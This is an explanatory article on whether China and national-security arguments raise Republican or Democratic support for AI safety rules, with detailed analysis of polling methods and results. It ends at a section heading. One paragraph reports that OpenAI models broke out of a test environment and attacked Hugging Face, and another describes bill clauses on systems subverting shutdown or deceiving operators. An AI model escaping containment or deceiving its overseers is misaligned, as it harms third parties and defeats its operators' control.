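# China and national security as arguments for AI safety: how Republicans and Democrats respond

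## What the China and national-security framings say, and how their appeal is measured

The United States and China lead the world in developing advanced artificial intelligence, and Americans who argue about how to govern it usually bring up China. The rules in dispute would require developers to test their systems, guard them against theft, report accidents, or shut down dangerous ones. Congress had passed no general law of this kind by the end of November 2026, but Colorado, California, Utah and Texas have laws that set some AI rules for private companies, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to stop states from writing their own AI rules.

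Advocates on both sides present AI safety rules as a matter of rivalry with China. Political scientists call this framing. The speaker chooses which consideration to put first, and this changes the standard by which listeners judge the policy. A voter may think of a compulsory safety test as consumer protection, red tape or a defence against spies, depending on how an advocate introduces it. People who want such rules need to know whether talk of China wins over Republicans, Democrats or both. They also need to weigh any added support against the risk that the same talk speeds up the race between the two countries or draws attention away from AI systems that escape human control.

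### Four arguments

The racing argument is that safety rules slow American companies and so hand the lead to China. Trump made it in social media posts on 14 September 2026, dismissing warnings of an AI catastrophe as a hoax and arguing that a slowdown would squander the American lead (Basu 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). His adviser David Sacks had already used it against state legislatures in March, writing that fifty different sets of rules would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race". Companies made the argument earlier. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) quotes the submissions that OpenAI and Google sent to the government in March 2025, when it was drafting its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

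The security framing presents AI safety measures as defence against hostile states, spies, terrorists or hackers. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, used it when they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Under their bill, anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. A developer who refused would pay at least $1 million a day. The testers would look for "adverse AI incidents", including the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist organisation turns a system into a weapon. Hawley said in a press release quoted by FedScoop that Congress must not let national security "take a back seat to AI". At the time, the White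 House was warning that regulation could hamper competition with China, as Axios noted in *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025).

Supporters of the denial argument want to keep advanced AI, chips or models from adversaries. In August 2026 Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, and Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced four bills that would tighten export controls, double the time limit for prosecuting violations to ten years and require annual reports on China's AI capabilities. Husted said China's strategy "has never been to compete, but to steal and exploit". The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its version of the reporting bill 47 to 0 in January, according to *US senators target China tech loopholes*, by the Indian news agency IANS. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the House leaders of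 both parties, Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, backed adding chip restrictions to the year-end defence bill. None of these measures would require American developers to do any testing, so a vote for them is poor evidence of support for safety rules.

The shared-threat framing presents dangerous AI as a threat to both the United States and China that each has reason to prevent. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that if each government strips away safeguards to outrun the other, both become more exposed, first to machine-made propaganda, later to bioweapons in more hands, and finally to systems that neither can control. Chinese officials' alarm about AI is not by itself evidence for his argument. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that AI endangered his country, but NDTV, in *SICK Conspiracy*, reported that he feared foreign powers using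 it and singled out American models for their hacking abilities. His warning is the Chinese version of the security framing. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill comes close to the shared-threat framing by referring to "existential threats to humanity", but it has no provision for dealing with other governments.

### Who makes them

Republicans are divided on oversight. Trump, Sacks and Speaker Johnson want Congress to leave companies largely alone; Johnson said it should "not smother American innovation". Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed letting developers apply for waivers from regulations that impede their work. Hawley wants mandatory testing. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that two other Republicans have bills with Democrats. Nathaniel Moran of Texas and Ted Lieu of California have a bill to require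 a "kill switch" that a human can operate, and Jay Obernolte of California wrote the Frontier Act, a broad regulatory bill, with Lori Trahan of Massachusetts.

Obernolte does not fit neatly on either side. He has also worked on preemption, a federal law or order that blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules, which Mintz, a law firm, in *2026 AI Policy And Semiconductor Outlook* (2026), describes as contested even within his party. (The Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.)

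Democrats, who won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, lean towards rules. Warner uses both the security framing and the denial argument. His office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) describes a letter in which he and four other Democratic senators questioned how the administration judges the national security risk of new models under its voluntary review. But Democrats talk about the race too. Warner says the United States "must continue to lead", and the founders of a new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus promise to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

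Industry is also divided. When the White House published its plan for preemption in March 2026, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz welcomed it, while the Alliance for Secure AI and Public First Action, a group backed by the AI company Anthropic, attacked it (Gold, 2026, *The White House just laid out how it wants to regulate AI*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a 2025 essay on export controls that companies in democracies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail". But in September 2026 he called on companies to slow down, and Trump attacked him by name.

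### One premise, opposite conclusions

Most of these people agree that Chinese developers are close behind. Abiri, drawing on Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Supporters of the racing argument conclude that the United States must not delay. Husted and Warner conclude that Washington must cut off the supplies and secrets that help China keep up. People who use the security framing conclude that a close rival makes American laboratories a target for theft, so they need guards and inspectors. Abiri concludes that speed achieves very little. If rivals can erase a lead within months, a country that permanently gives up its safeguards gets only a short-lived advantage in return.

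The phrase "national security" is just as adaptable. The White House plan would bar states from regulating AI development because of its "key foreign policy and national security implications" (quoted in National Law Review, *The Politics of AI Regulation*, 2026). Hawley cites national security to justify federal inspectors.

The case for racing depends heavily on how long a lead lasts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose adherents expect AI systems to take over the work of AI research. Progress would then compound, and a lead of a few months could widen until nobody could catch up. For someone who believes this, a two percent gap is a reason to speed up, and how fast rivals caught up before that point is weak evidence of whether they could do so afterward. Abiri's evidence is therefore strongest against people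 who expect progress to continue roughly as it has.

Participants in the debate also disagree about how regulation affects innovation. Abiri contends that well-designed regulation often speeds up innovation, but he acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental rules, a weak guide to how a compulsory test would affect an AI company. If Chinese progress comes partly from copying American models, a faster American industry also gives its Chinese rivals more to copy.

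### Stolen weights, copied answers and loss of control

A current AI system consists of model weights, the numbers that a developer obtains by training it on huge amounts of data. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the nonprofit research organisation RAND, explained why a thief would want them. Training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which is easier to steal and might even be inferred from the weights, and computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost in 2024 of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief can also use the model without the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

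RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 routes to a model's weights. Attackers can exploit software flaws, including some that already have a patch, or use stolen login details, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *Picking AI's Brain*. They can also trick employees, and the most extreme route RAND lists is a military takeover. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and neither leak is a known case of foreign espionage. Because a leading model's weights fill terabytes, developers can detect or block copying more easily than they can stop an engineer from leaving with an idea. In later work, RAND judged such algorithmic insights harder to protect than weights.

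In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had drawn billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 and used them to train their own. This technique, called distillation, imitates a model without obtaining its weights. Better security for the weights would therefore not prevent it, so companies have to police accounts and access instead.

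Misalignment is a different problem from the theft or deliberate misuse of an AI system. A misaligned system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and in the worst case people lose control of it. Misalignment could arise even in a well-guarded laboratory, with no thief or malicious user involved. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill treats these dangers separately. One clause covers weaponisation by an adversary. Others cover "loss-of-control" scenarios, in which a system departs from its operators' intentions or subverts shutdown, and "scheming", in which it deceives its operators about its abilities or aims.

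In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a supposedly secure test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. No foreign spy was involved. Law360 reported in *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* that members of both parties cited the hack when they proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of catastrophic harm. The models had acted beyond the scope their operators intended, which is enough to meet the Hawley-Blumenthal definition of loss of control, regardless of their goals.

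Amadori and colleagues trace the deepest disagreement to whether the builders of a superhuman AI could control it. Adherents of the dominance doctrine assume they could, so they care most about who builds it first. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect the builders to lose control, so to them it hardly matters who the builders are. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill can appeal to both camps. Hawley cited national security when he introduced it, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff work mainly on the risk that AI destroys humanity, endorsed it. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praised the bill as a step towards preventing "catastrophic and existential risks".

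### How researchers measure appeal

A bill can be promoted with several messages, so a poll that finds support for it does not show which message persuaded people. The simplest polls ask whether people support or oppose a policy. Respondents tend to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes, a habit called acquiescence, and they have no reason to oppose a safeguard when the question mentions no drawback. Large majorities for "safety testing" may therefore show only that few people dislike the idea.

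Questions about the race have the same weakness. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey that asked 2,000 Americans to rate, from 0 to 10, how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, and how concerned they would be if China did. On each question, 72 percent answered 6 or higher. RAND's analysts read this as a "resounding yes" to the idea that the country must win, but the survey did not ask what respondents would give up for the lead, and somebody who rates leadership at 10 may rate safety at 10 as well. The analysts also point out that DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in both major American app stores and that a third of adults use TikTok, so the concern people express in surveys evidently does not always keep them from using Chinese apps.

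A forced-choice question makes respondents pick one of two positions, such as slower development with safety rules or faster development to stay ahead of China. It shows priorities that a support-or-oppose question misses. But the pollster writes both options, and setting safety against speed assumes the racing argument's main premise, that rules slow companies down. Respondents who reject that premise have no suitable answer unless the pollster offers "neither" or "unsure."

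Party breakdowns show the partisan gap, the difference in support between Republicans and Democrats in percentage points, but they are based on far fewer people than the headline figure. For a random sample of *n* people, the margin of error at the usual 95 percent confidence level is about 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), where *p* is the share giving an answer. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly. The margins for a poll of 1,000 adults that includes 300 Republicans and 300 Democrats are calculated below.

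| What the pollster wants to know | People behind the estimate | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Support among all adults | 1,000 | ±3 |
| Support among Republicans | 300 | ±6 |
| Partisan gap | 300 in each party | ±8 |
| Effect of a message on Republicans | 150 who saw it, 150 who did not | ±11 |
| Difference between the message's effects on the two parties | 150 in each of four groups | ±16 |

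Pollsters also weight their samples to match the population, which usually widens these margins of error. A five-point difference in such a poll could be due to chance, so it is not enough to show that a China message "works better with Republicans."

Many polls use opt-in panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys, often for small rewards. The margin-of-error formula assumes a random sample of the public, so a margin reported for an opt-in panel depends on the polling firm's assumption that weighting has removed the differences between volunteers and everyone else.

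Opt-in samples are less of a problem in a survey experiment. Researchers randomly assign respondents different messages, perhaps one about Chinese spies and one about accidents, and then ask everyone the same policy question. Because the assignment is random, they can reasonably attribute a difference in answers larger than the margin of error to the message, at least among the people in the sample.

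Advocates often commission message tests, which are looser than experiments and in which respondents may simply rate how convincing they find each of several arguments. Without random assignment, such a test shows which argument people like to hear, but not whether any of them changed people's minds. Even a good experiment usually leaves out the counterargument. Outside the survey, a Republican who hears the security framing will also hear the president call the danger a hoax. That is an elite cue, a signal from party leaders that voters use to form an opinion, and it may outweigh the message.

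### Who commissions the polls

The organisation that pays for a poll usually chooses the questions and decides whether to publish the results, while a commercial firm such as YouGov often does the interviewing. The AI Policy Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation all commission polls and campaign for AI rules. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that has also polled on AI, opposes federal preemption of state AI laws. The Special Competitive Studies Project, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, has run AI surveys with Gallup and works to keep the United States ahead of China in technology.

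The Pew Research Center, the AP-NORC Center, Gallup itself and the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation do not campaign on AI legislation. The Maryland program shows respondents arguments for and against a proposal before asking their opinion of it. RAND advises governments and recommends policies but does not lobby for AI bills. It paid for its 2025 survey with operating income and philanthropic gifts.

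## Polls that ask voters to choose between safety and staying ahead of China

When polls ask Americans to choose between careful AI development and staying ahead of China, they usually choose careful development, and so do Republicans. The margin varies widely between polls. In December 2025, a Fox News survey found careful development ahead of rapid development by 61 points. Three months later, another firm asked voters whether light regulation or a Chinese lead was the bigger risk, and they named light regulation by a margin of only 10 points. Public opinion rarely moves that far in so short a time, so the different questions probably explain the gap.

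### Caution with no price attached

Support for safety rules is highest when the question doesn't ask respondents to give anything up. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters on 12–15 December what the "top priority" of American AI policy should be. The choices were "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" and "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States". Eighty percent chose careful development and 19 percent rapid advancement. Fox News reported a majority for careful development in both parties, and a larger one among Democrats. The sample is good. A Democratic and a Republican firm ran the poll together, drew names at random from a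 national voter file and interviewed about three quarters of the respondents by phone.

The careful answer included no drawback, however, so a voter who assumes that American companies would stay ahead anyway could choose it without giving anything up. Voters could also support "careful development" without wanting new laws. In the same survey, 28 percent said they trusted the tech industry most to regulate AI, slightly more than chose Congress or the states.

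Naming China seems to have made little difference. In May 2026, Fox polled 1,002 voters without mentioning a rival, and the split was again 80 to 19 (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The May poll asked voters to choose between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation, so the match with December is only suggestive. Seventy-seven percent of Republicans and 83 percent of Democrats chose the public interest.

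Gallup asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 80 percent agreed, including 79 percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats. Only 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. But slower development is a vague loss, and the question did not ask people to consider China gaining from it. Asking about "maintaining" rules may also have raised support, because it suggests that the protections already exist and someone wants to remove them.

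The AI Policy Institute polled 1,040 Americans in late June 2024 and shared the results with TIME. Seventy-five percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats preferred "taking a careful controlled approach", which meant blocking the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. The alternative was to move "as fast as possible" and be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

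In that pairing, the careful answer also included a tough stance toward adversaries, so a Republican who worries about China could pick it without ranking safety above national strength. The lack of a partisan gap is therefore encouraging for advocates who use the security framing, but it does not show that mentioning adversaries caused the agreement. To test that, the institute would have needed to show a second group of respondents the careful answer without any mention of adversaries.

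Support for caution was lower on another of the institute's questions. Half of the respondents wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent anyone from building a powerful AI system, through safety limits and "aggressive testing requirements". Twenty-three percent wanted to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage, and about a quarter took neither side. Daniel Colson, the institute's executive director, told TIME that people want a third way between stopping AI and giving industry free rein, and that most choose it "when we present that in the polling". He may well be right about what people want, but a pollster can also obtain a majority by presenting a middle option.

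### When caution may cost the lead

In March 2025, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,299 registered voters to choose between two approaches to AI, each with a stated drawback. Its report, *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, found that 62 percent wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation". Twenty percent preferred fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if that made AI riskier. Most Republicans chose the strict rules.

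In the same survey, 80 percent of Republicans called trying to preserve the American lead over China worthwhile, compared with 61 percent of independents and 53 percent of Democrats. More than half of Republicans also chose strict rules, so at least 30 percent must have held both views, and perhaps a majority did.

The firm polled 2,702 voters on 3–7 April 2026, this time mentioning that stricter rules could mean losing the lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority still preferred stricter rules "even if it means potentially ceding the lead". Swartz, the firm's head of product, writes that more Republicans want regulation than oppose it, whereas in 2025 he could report a majority in each party. The mention of China may have reduced Republican support, but Republicans had also spent another year hearing Trump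 and Sacks argue that rules help Beijing. Because both the question and the political climate changed, comparing the two surveys cannot show how much each mattered.

Napolitan News Service (2026), the outlet of the pollster Scott Rasmussen, asked 1,000 registered voters on 9–10 March whether light or strict regulation of AI was the bigger risk. Forty-three percent chose letting companies develop AI with little regulation, 33 percent chose strict regulations that "might allow countries like China" to become the world leader, and 23 percent were not sure. In Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026), 48 percent of Republicans and 42 percent of Democrats named light regulation as the bigger risk. The six-point gap could easily be chance in a poll of this size, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if the mention of China pushed Republicans towards the racing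 argument.

### The split among Trump voters

The president's most committed supporters are the least likely to put AI safety ahead of beating China. POLITICO's *Poll* of May 2026 gave voters a choice between making sure AI is safe and well regulated, even if that means China develops faster, and developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identify with his "Make America Great Again" movement split evenly, at 42 percent for each option. Among his other voters, 54 percent chose safety.

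This wording is the least favourable to caution in any of these polls, because respondents who choose safety must accept Chinese progress as the result. The president and his advisers had been arguing against caution for more than a year but had not persuaded a majority of MAGA voters to give up safeguards for speed.

About three in four Trump voters wanted the government involved in AI, through either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to work out. Only 13 percent wanted Washington to stay out and leave AI to the market. The three-in-four figure slightly overstates support for regulation, since voters who are content with broad principles may dislike compulsory testing. Dean Ball, who led the writing of Trump's AI Action Plan, told POLITICO that most Republican voters "are not buying this idea" that having no rules would be best.

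Fifty-one percent of the non-MAGA Trump voters expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, against 42 percent of the MAGA voters, so fear for jobs may explain some of the demand for safeguards. Fear of China explains less. Only 43 percent of the non-MAGA voters thought the administration had done enough to ensure that the United States leads in AI, compared with 55 percent of the MAGA voters. If worry about the lead were driving the answers, the non-MAGA voters should have been more eager to move fast. Loyalty to Trump would account for both results, since a loyal voter would approve of his record and adopt his priorities, but the poll did not test that.

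A later POLITICO poll, from September 2026, found that 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially lose ground to reduce that risk (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead. In Change Research's April poll, a majority had accepted a possible Chinese lead, but in return for stricter rules. Slowing down is a bigger request than stricter rules, because a voter can imagine rules that cost American companies very little, while a slowdown by definition delays them.

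### The same voters, before and after a warning about China

The comparisons so far all involve different people, questions and months. In May 2024, a conservative group came closer to isolating the effect of China by asking the same people the same question twice. For America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat*, the polling firm McLaughlin & Associates and Gingrich360, former House Speaker Newt Gingrich's company, surveyed 2,000 registered voters online. They asked whether people preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that "put limits on its development". Sixty-six percent chose limits and 19 percent chose speed.

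The pollsters then said that slowing AI development in the United States could let China and its Communist Party become the world leader in AI, and asked which was the greater danger to Americans. Forty-three percent chose Chinese leadership and 36 percent chose rapid development in the United States. The pollsters also asked how much respondents trusted the Chinese Communist Party to keep to an international agreement on AI. When they repeated the original question, limits led by only 50 percent to 33 percent.

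In 2024 the racing argument reduced support for safety rules about as much among Democrats as among Republicans. Support for limits fell from 66 to 50 percent among Republicans, from 64 to 50 among Democrats and from 67 to 51 among independents. Support for speed rose by 16 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats, a difference that could be sampling error. The shifts were similar even though more Republicans than Democrats, 47 percent to 37, feared Chinese leadership more than rapid American development.

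The design has weaknesses. Every respondent heard the warning, so there was no control group, and people who hear a question for the second time may guess that the pollster wants a new answer. Others stick to their first answer to look consistent, which would hide part of the effect. Respondents also heard only one side of the argument. They did not hear, for example, that a Chinese company can copy or steal from a fast-moving American one. The survey took place eight months before DeepSeek's app topped the American download charts, so a similar warning today might already be familiar to many voters and change fewer minds.

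The sponsor says that the threat of China can weaken support for restrictions, but that rapid development "is still a minority position". It reads too much into one number when it says that 14 percent of Americans changed their minds. Fourteen points is the net shift towards speed, and more people may have changed their minds, some in the opposite direction.

Here are the wordings side by side, with the cautious share first in each result.

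| Poll | Cautious answer | Racing answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024 (second asking, after the warning) | Limits on AI development | Development as quickly as possible | 50–33 overall; Republicans 50–35, Democrats 50–36 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and adversaries | As fast as possible, to be first with extremely powerful AI | 75% of each party chose caution |
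| Change Research, March 2025 | Strict rules, even if innovation slows | Fewer rules, even if AI is riskier | 62–20; majority of each party for caution |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to address risks at home | Rapid advancement to stay ahead of China and others | 80–19; majority of each party for caution |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Light regulation is the bigger risk | Strict rules that might let China lead are the bigger risk | 43–33; 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats for caution |
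| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Opposition to stricter rules | Majority for caution; more Republicans for than against |
| POLITICO, May 2026 | Safe, well-regulated AI, even if China develops faster | Speed to beat China, even with fewer safeguards | MAGA Trump voters 42–42; 54% of other Trump voters for caution |

Voters favor caution by the widest margins when it has no stated downside, as in Fox's poll, or when it also protects the country from enemies, as in the AI Policy Institute's. The margin is smaller when China might pull ahead. When caution would mean a gain for China, it ties among MAGA Trump voters and still gets 54 percent among Trump's other voters. Those figures are hard to compare with the others because POLITICO reported them only for Trump voters, and Democrats given the same wording would presumably have been more cautious.

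Napolitan's result also differs from what America's New Majority Project found on relative risk. In the Project's 2024 poll, more people feared a Chinese lead than rapid American development, while in Napolitan's 2026 poll, more feared light regulation than a Chinese lead. Opinion of AI worsened between the two polls. By Napolitan's count, the share calling AI programs good for America fell from 48 percent in July 2025 to 39 percent in March 2026. But the 2024 pollsters also began by telling respondents that slowing down could hand the lead to China, while Napolitan included that possibility in one of the answers and said only that it "might" happen. A campaigner for either side could choose whichever question gave the result they wanted.

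### Ahead of China, but slower

In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026, most Americans appeared to take both sides of the argument. Most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but the general preference was to slow AI down. Very few wanted to stop it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

CBS asked about these things separately, so nobody had to reconcile them. The two majorities can also consist partly of different people. If 60 percent held each view, as few as 20 percent would need to hold both. The views do not strictly conflict either, since a country can slow down and still move faster than China. Somebody who believes the United States has a comfortable lead can want both, and so can somebody who wants China to slow down as well. The first position is harder to defend for the many people who think China is already ahead. In a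 June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), Americans were three times as likely to say China was ahead as to say the United States was.

People also seem to have separate reasons for wanting AI and for fearing it. In an April 2026 Fox News survey, competitiveness with other countries was the only area in which more voters thought AI helps than hurts, by 38 percent to 32. On privacy, 63 percent said it hurts and 13 percent said it helps, and on jobs, 56 percent said it hurts and 21 percent said it helps. A voter with these views can want AI in order to compete with other countries and still want it developed slowly because of privacy and jobs. "Slow down" is also the middle option between racing and stopping, and many respondents choose a middle option when a poll offers one. POLITICO's September question presented slowing down as risking falling behind, and respondents were divided.

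Pollsters can avoid forcing a choice by asking people to rate several goals. The AP-NORC Center did this in a September 2026 poll, which the Associated Press covered in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, published in the Los Angeles Times. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents could have rated every goal highly, so the lower rating for competition suggests that they consider it less important. Republicans rated competition higher than Democrats did, but most people in both parties wanted human control.

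Losing control of AI is the danger that the security framing tends to leave out, and it drew wide agreement in both parties without any mention of spies or hostile states. That bears on how much advocates need to mention China. The ratings don't show which goal Republicans would drop, safety or staying ahead of China, if told that the two conflict.

A poll for the Human Artistry Campaign has the same limit, and its sponsor has a greater stake in the result. The campaign is a coalition of creative organisations that lobbies for responsible use of AI, and its members include actors, musicians and writers whose jobs AI threatens. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports that support for guardrails and copyright protection ran higher than the belief that it is important for America to lead China in technology. These were separate statements, so a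 respondent who agreed with all of them counted towards each.

### Strength of feeling, votes and party leaders

A forced choice does not distinguish weak preferences from strong ones. Fox's December poll gives some idea of which are more common. Voters rated their concern about ten subjects, and AI ranked eighth. Sixty-three percent were extremely or very concerned about AI, including 32 percent who were extremely concerned. For inflation and high prices, the figures were 90 and 61 percent. By May 2026, 40 percent called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to Balara, but that question did not compare AI with prices or healthcare.

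The Human Artistry Campaign calls its subject "a vote-moving issue". But AI can move votes only if voters think the candidates differ on it, and many do not. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. A senator who votes against a popular safety bill therefore runs less risk than an 80 percent poll result suggests, at least until an opponent draws wide attention to the vote.

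Cues from party leaders may also change the answers, but none of these trade-off questions attached a politician's name to either side. There are hints that such cues matter. In late May and early June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 66 percent of Republicans and 71 percent of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, about half of Republicans and about three quarters of Democrats thought so, a gap of roughly 25 points, up from 5.

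Trump's resistance to a slowdown is one possible cause of the gap. But the two organisations recruit respondents differently and asked different questions, which could explain part of it. CBS News polled two days after Trump's posts of 14 September and reported that views of AI did not closely follow partisanship, though two days may be too short for a president's message to reach most of his voters. A survey experiment that told a random half of respondents where Trump stands would be a better test of his influence.

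## Party support for security measures: testing, audits, cyber rules and export bans

Voters who rank safety above beating China may still dislike a particular safety rule, so advocates need to know which rules Republicans accept and whether they accept them more readily as protection against enemies. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026 about similar measures in security language and in general safety language. Most Republicans supported each testing rule in the survey. Security language did little to raise their support, and the partisan gap on testing opened mainly because fewer Democrats agreed.

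The institute campaigns for AI rules, so the wording of its poll questions deserves scrutiny. It published every question in *AI Toplines* (2026). Most of the support-or-oppose questions give both a supporters' and a critics' argument, which is a harder test of support than asking people whether they favor safety. The respondents came from opt-in panels and included 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans.

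### Testing in two languages

When asked about a bill in Congress that would make companies test their most powerful AI systems before release, 72 percent of both Republicans and Democrats supported it. Another question described existing testing, in which government experts examine new models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks, bioweapons or nuclear attacks. Sixty-five percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats supported that.

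Republican support was 7 points lower for national-security testing than for the bill, and Democratic support was 16 points lower. The parties were tied on the bill, but Republican support for the testing was nine points higher than Democratic support. If the two questions differed only in their wording, the results would mean that the security framing reduces support in both parties, and more than twice as much among Democrats.

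But the question about the bill, on which the two parties tied, already used the security framing. It mentioned tests to ensure that systems "cannot be weaponized by bad actors" and included supporters' argument that the bill would stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology.

A better example of general safety language is the survey's question about a White House proposal for a formal safety review of advanced models, which supporters compared to checks on other products that could affect public safety. The question did not mention an enemy, and 66 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats favoured the proposal. Support for national-security testing was one point lower among Republicans and eight points lower among Democrats.

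| Measure in the June 2026 survey | Danger mentioned | Republicans | Democrats | Republican lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill requiring safety tests before release | Harm on a large scale, bad actors, adversaries | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Formal safety review | "Serious risks" to the public | 66% | 64% | +2 |
| Testing by government experts | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks | 65% | 56% | +9 |
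| Cybersecurity rules for developers | Foreign governments gaining access | 71% | 65% | +6 |
| Export controls on AI software and hardware | China, Russia and other adversaries | 72% | 61% | +11 |
| More safety review, chosen over a focus on fast development | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, infrastructure | 62% | 74% | −12 |
| Congress should address loss of control | Losing control of AI | 82% | 87% | −5 |
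| No smarter-than-human AI until developers can control it | Losing control of AI | 83% | 84% | −1 |
| Guaranteed "off switch" | None | 83% | 88% | −5 |

The institute's report claims that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but its list leaves out some weaker results. Clear majorities of Republicans still chose required review over voluntary review (62 percent) and government-led safety standards over company-led ones (61 percent).

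### Why the survey is not an experiment

The institute says it used "split-sample experiments" for several topics, which normally means showing different wordings to different random groups. But it seems to have asked every respondent all three testing questions, because *AI Crosstabs* (2026), its breakdown of the answers, lists the same 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans for each.

The questions also differ in who runs the tests. Under the bill, Congress would require companies to run them. In the national-security question, government experts run them, and critics warn of "too much influence over private technology companies". The order of the questions may matter too. National-security testing was the first policy question in the survey, while the bill came after 19 others, many of them about the dangers of AI, which may have made respondents more worried.

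Distrust of Trump may explain much of the Democratic drop. Eighty-six percent of the Democrats in the sample strongly disapproved of his performance as president, and the officials who run the tests work for him. Opposition among Democrats was 28 percent for the testing already under way, 24 percent for the White House review and 15 percent for the bill in Congress. Democrats were otherwise more willing than Republicans to put the government in charge, and 67 percent preferred government-led standards.

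Mentions of these dangers do not seem to put Democrats off. The institute also asked voters to choose between helping companies develop AI quickly and reviewing models for risks, again naming cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to choose reviews, a larger gap than the Republican lead in the earlier question. Republicans may have been drawn to the alternative because the question tied fast development to staying ahead of foreign competitors.

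Sampling error further weakens the case for a partisan effect. For groups of this size, the standard formula gives a margin of error of about 7 points on a partisan gap, but weighting increases it. The institute reports a margin of 4.2 points for the full sample, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample, and the same adjustment raises the margin on the gap to about 10 points. A nine-point Republican lead on national-security testing could therefore be chance, but the 16-point difference between Democrats' answers to the two questions is too large to be chance.

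The gap also depends on whether voters are grouped by party or by their 2024 vote. Sixty-one percent of Trump voters and 60 percent of Kamala Harris voters supported national-security testing, compared with 71 and 74 percent who supported the bill. Support fell by 10 and 14 points, respectively, and these changes were much more similar than those among self-described Republicans and Democrats. Many independents voted for Trump, and independents were less likely than Republicans to support this testing.

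### Stolen models and cybersecurity rules

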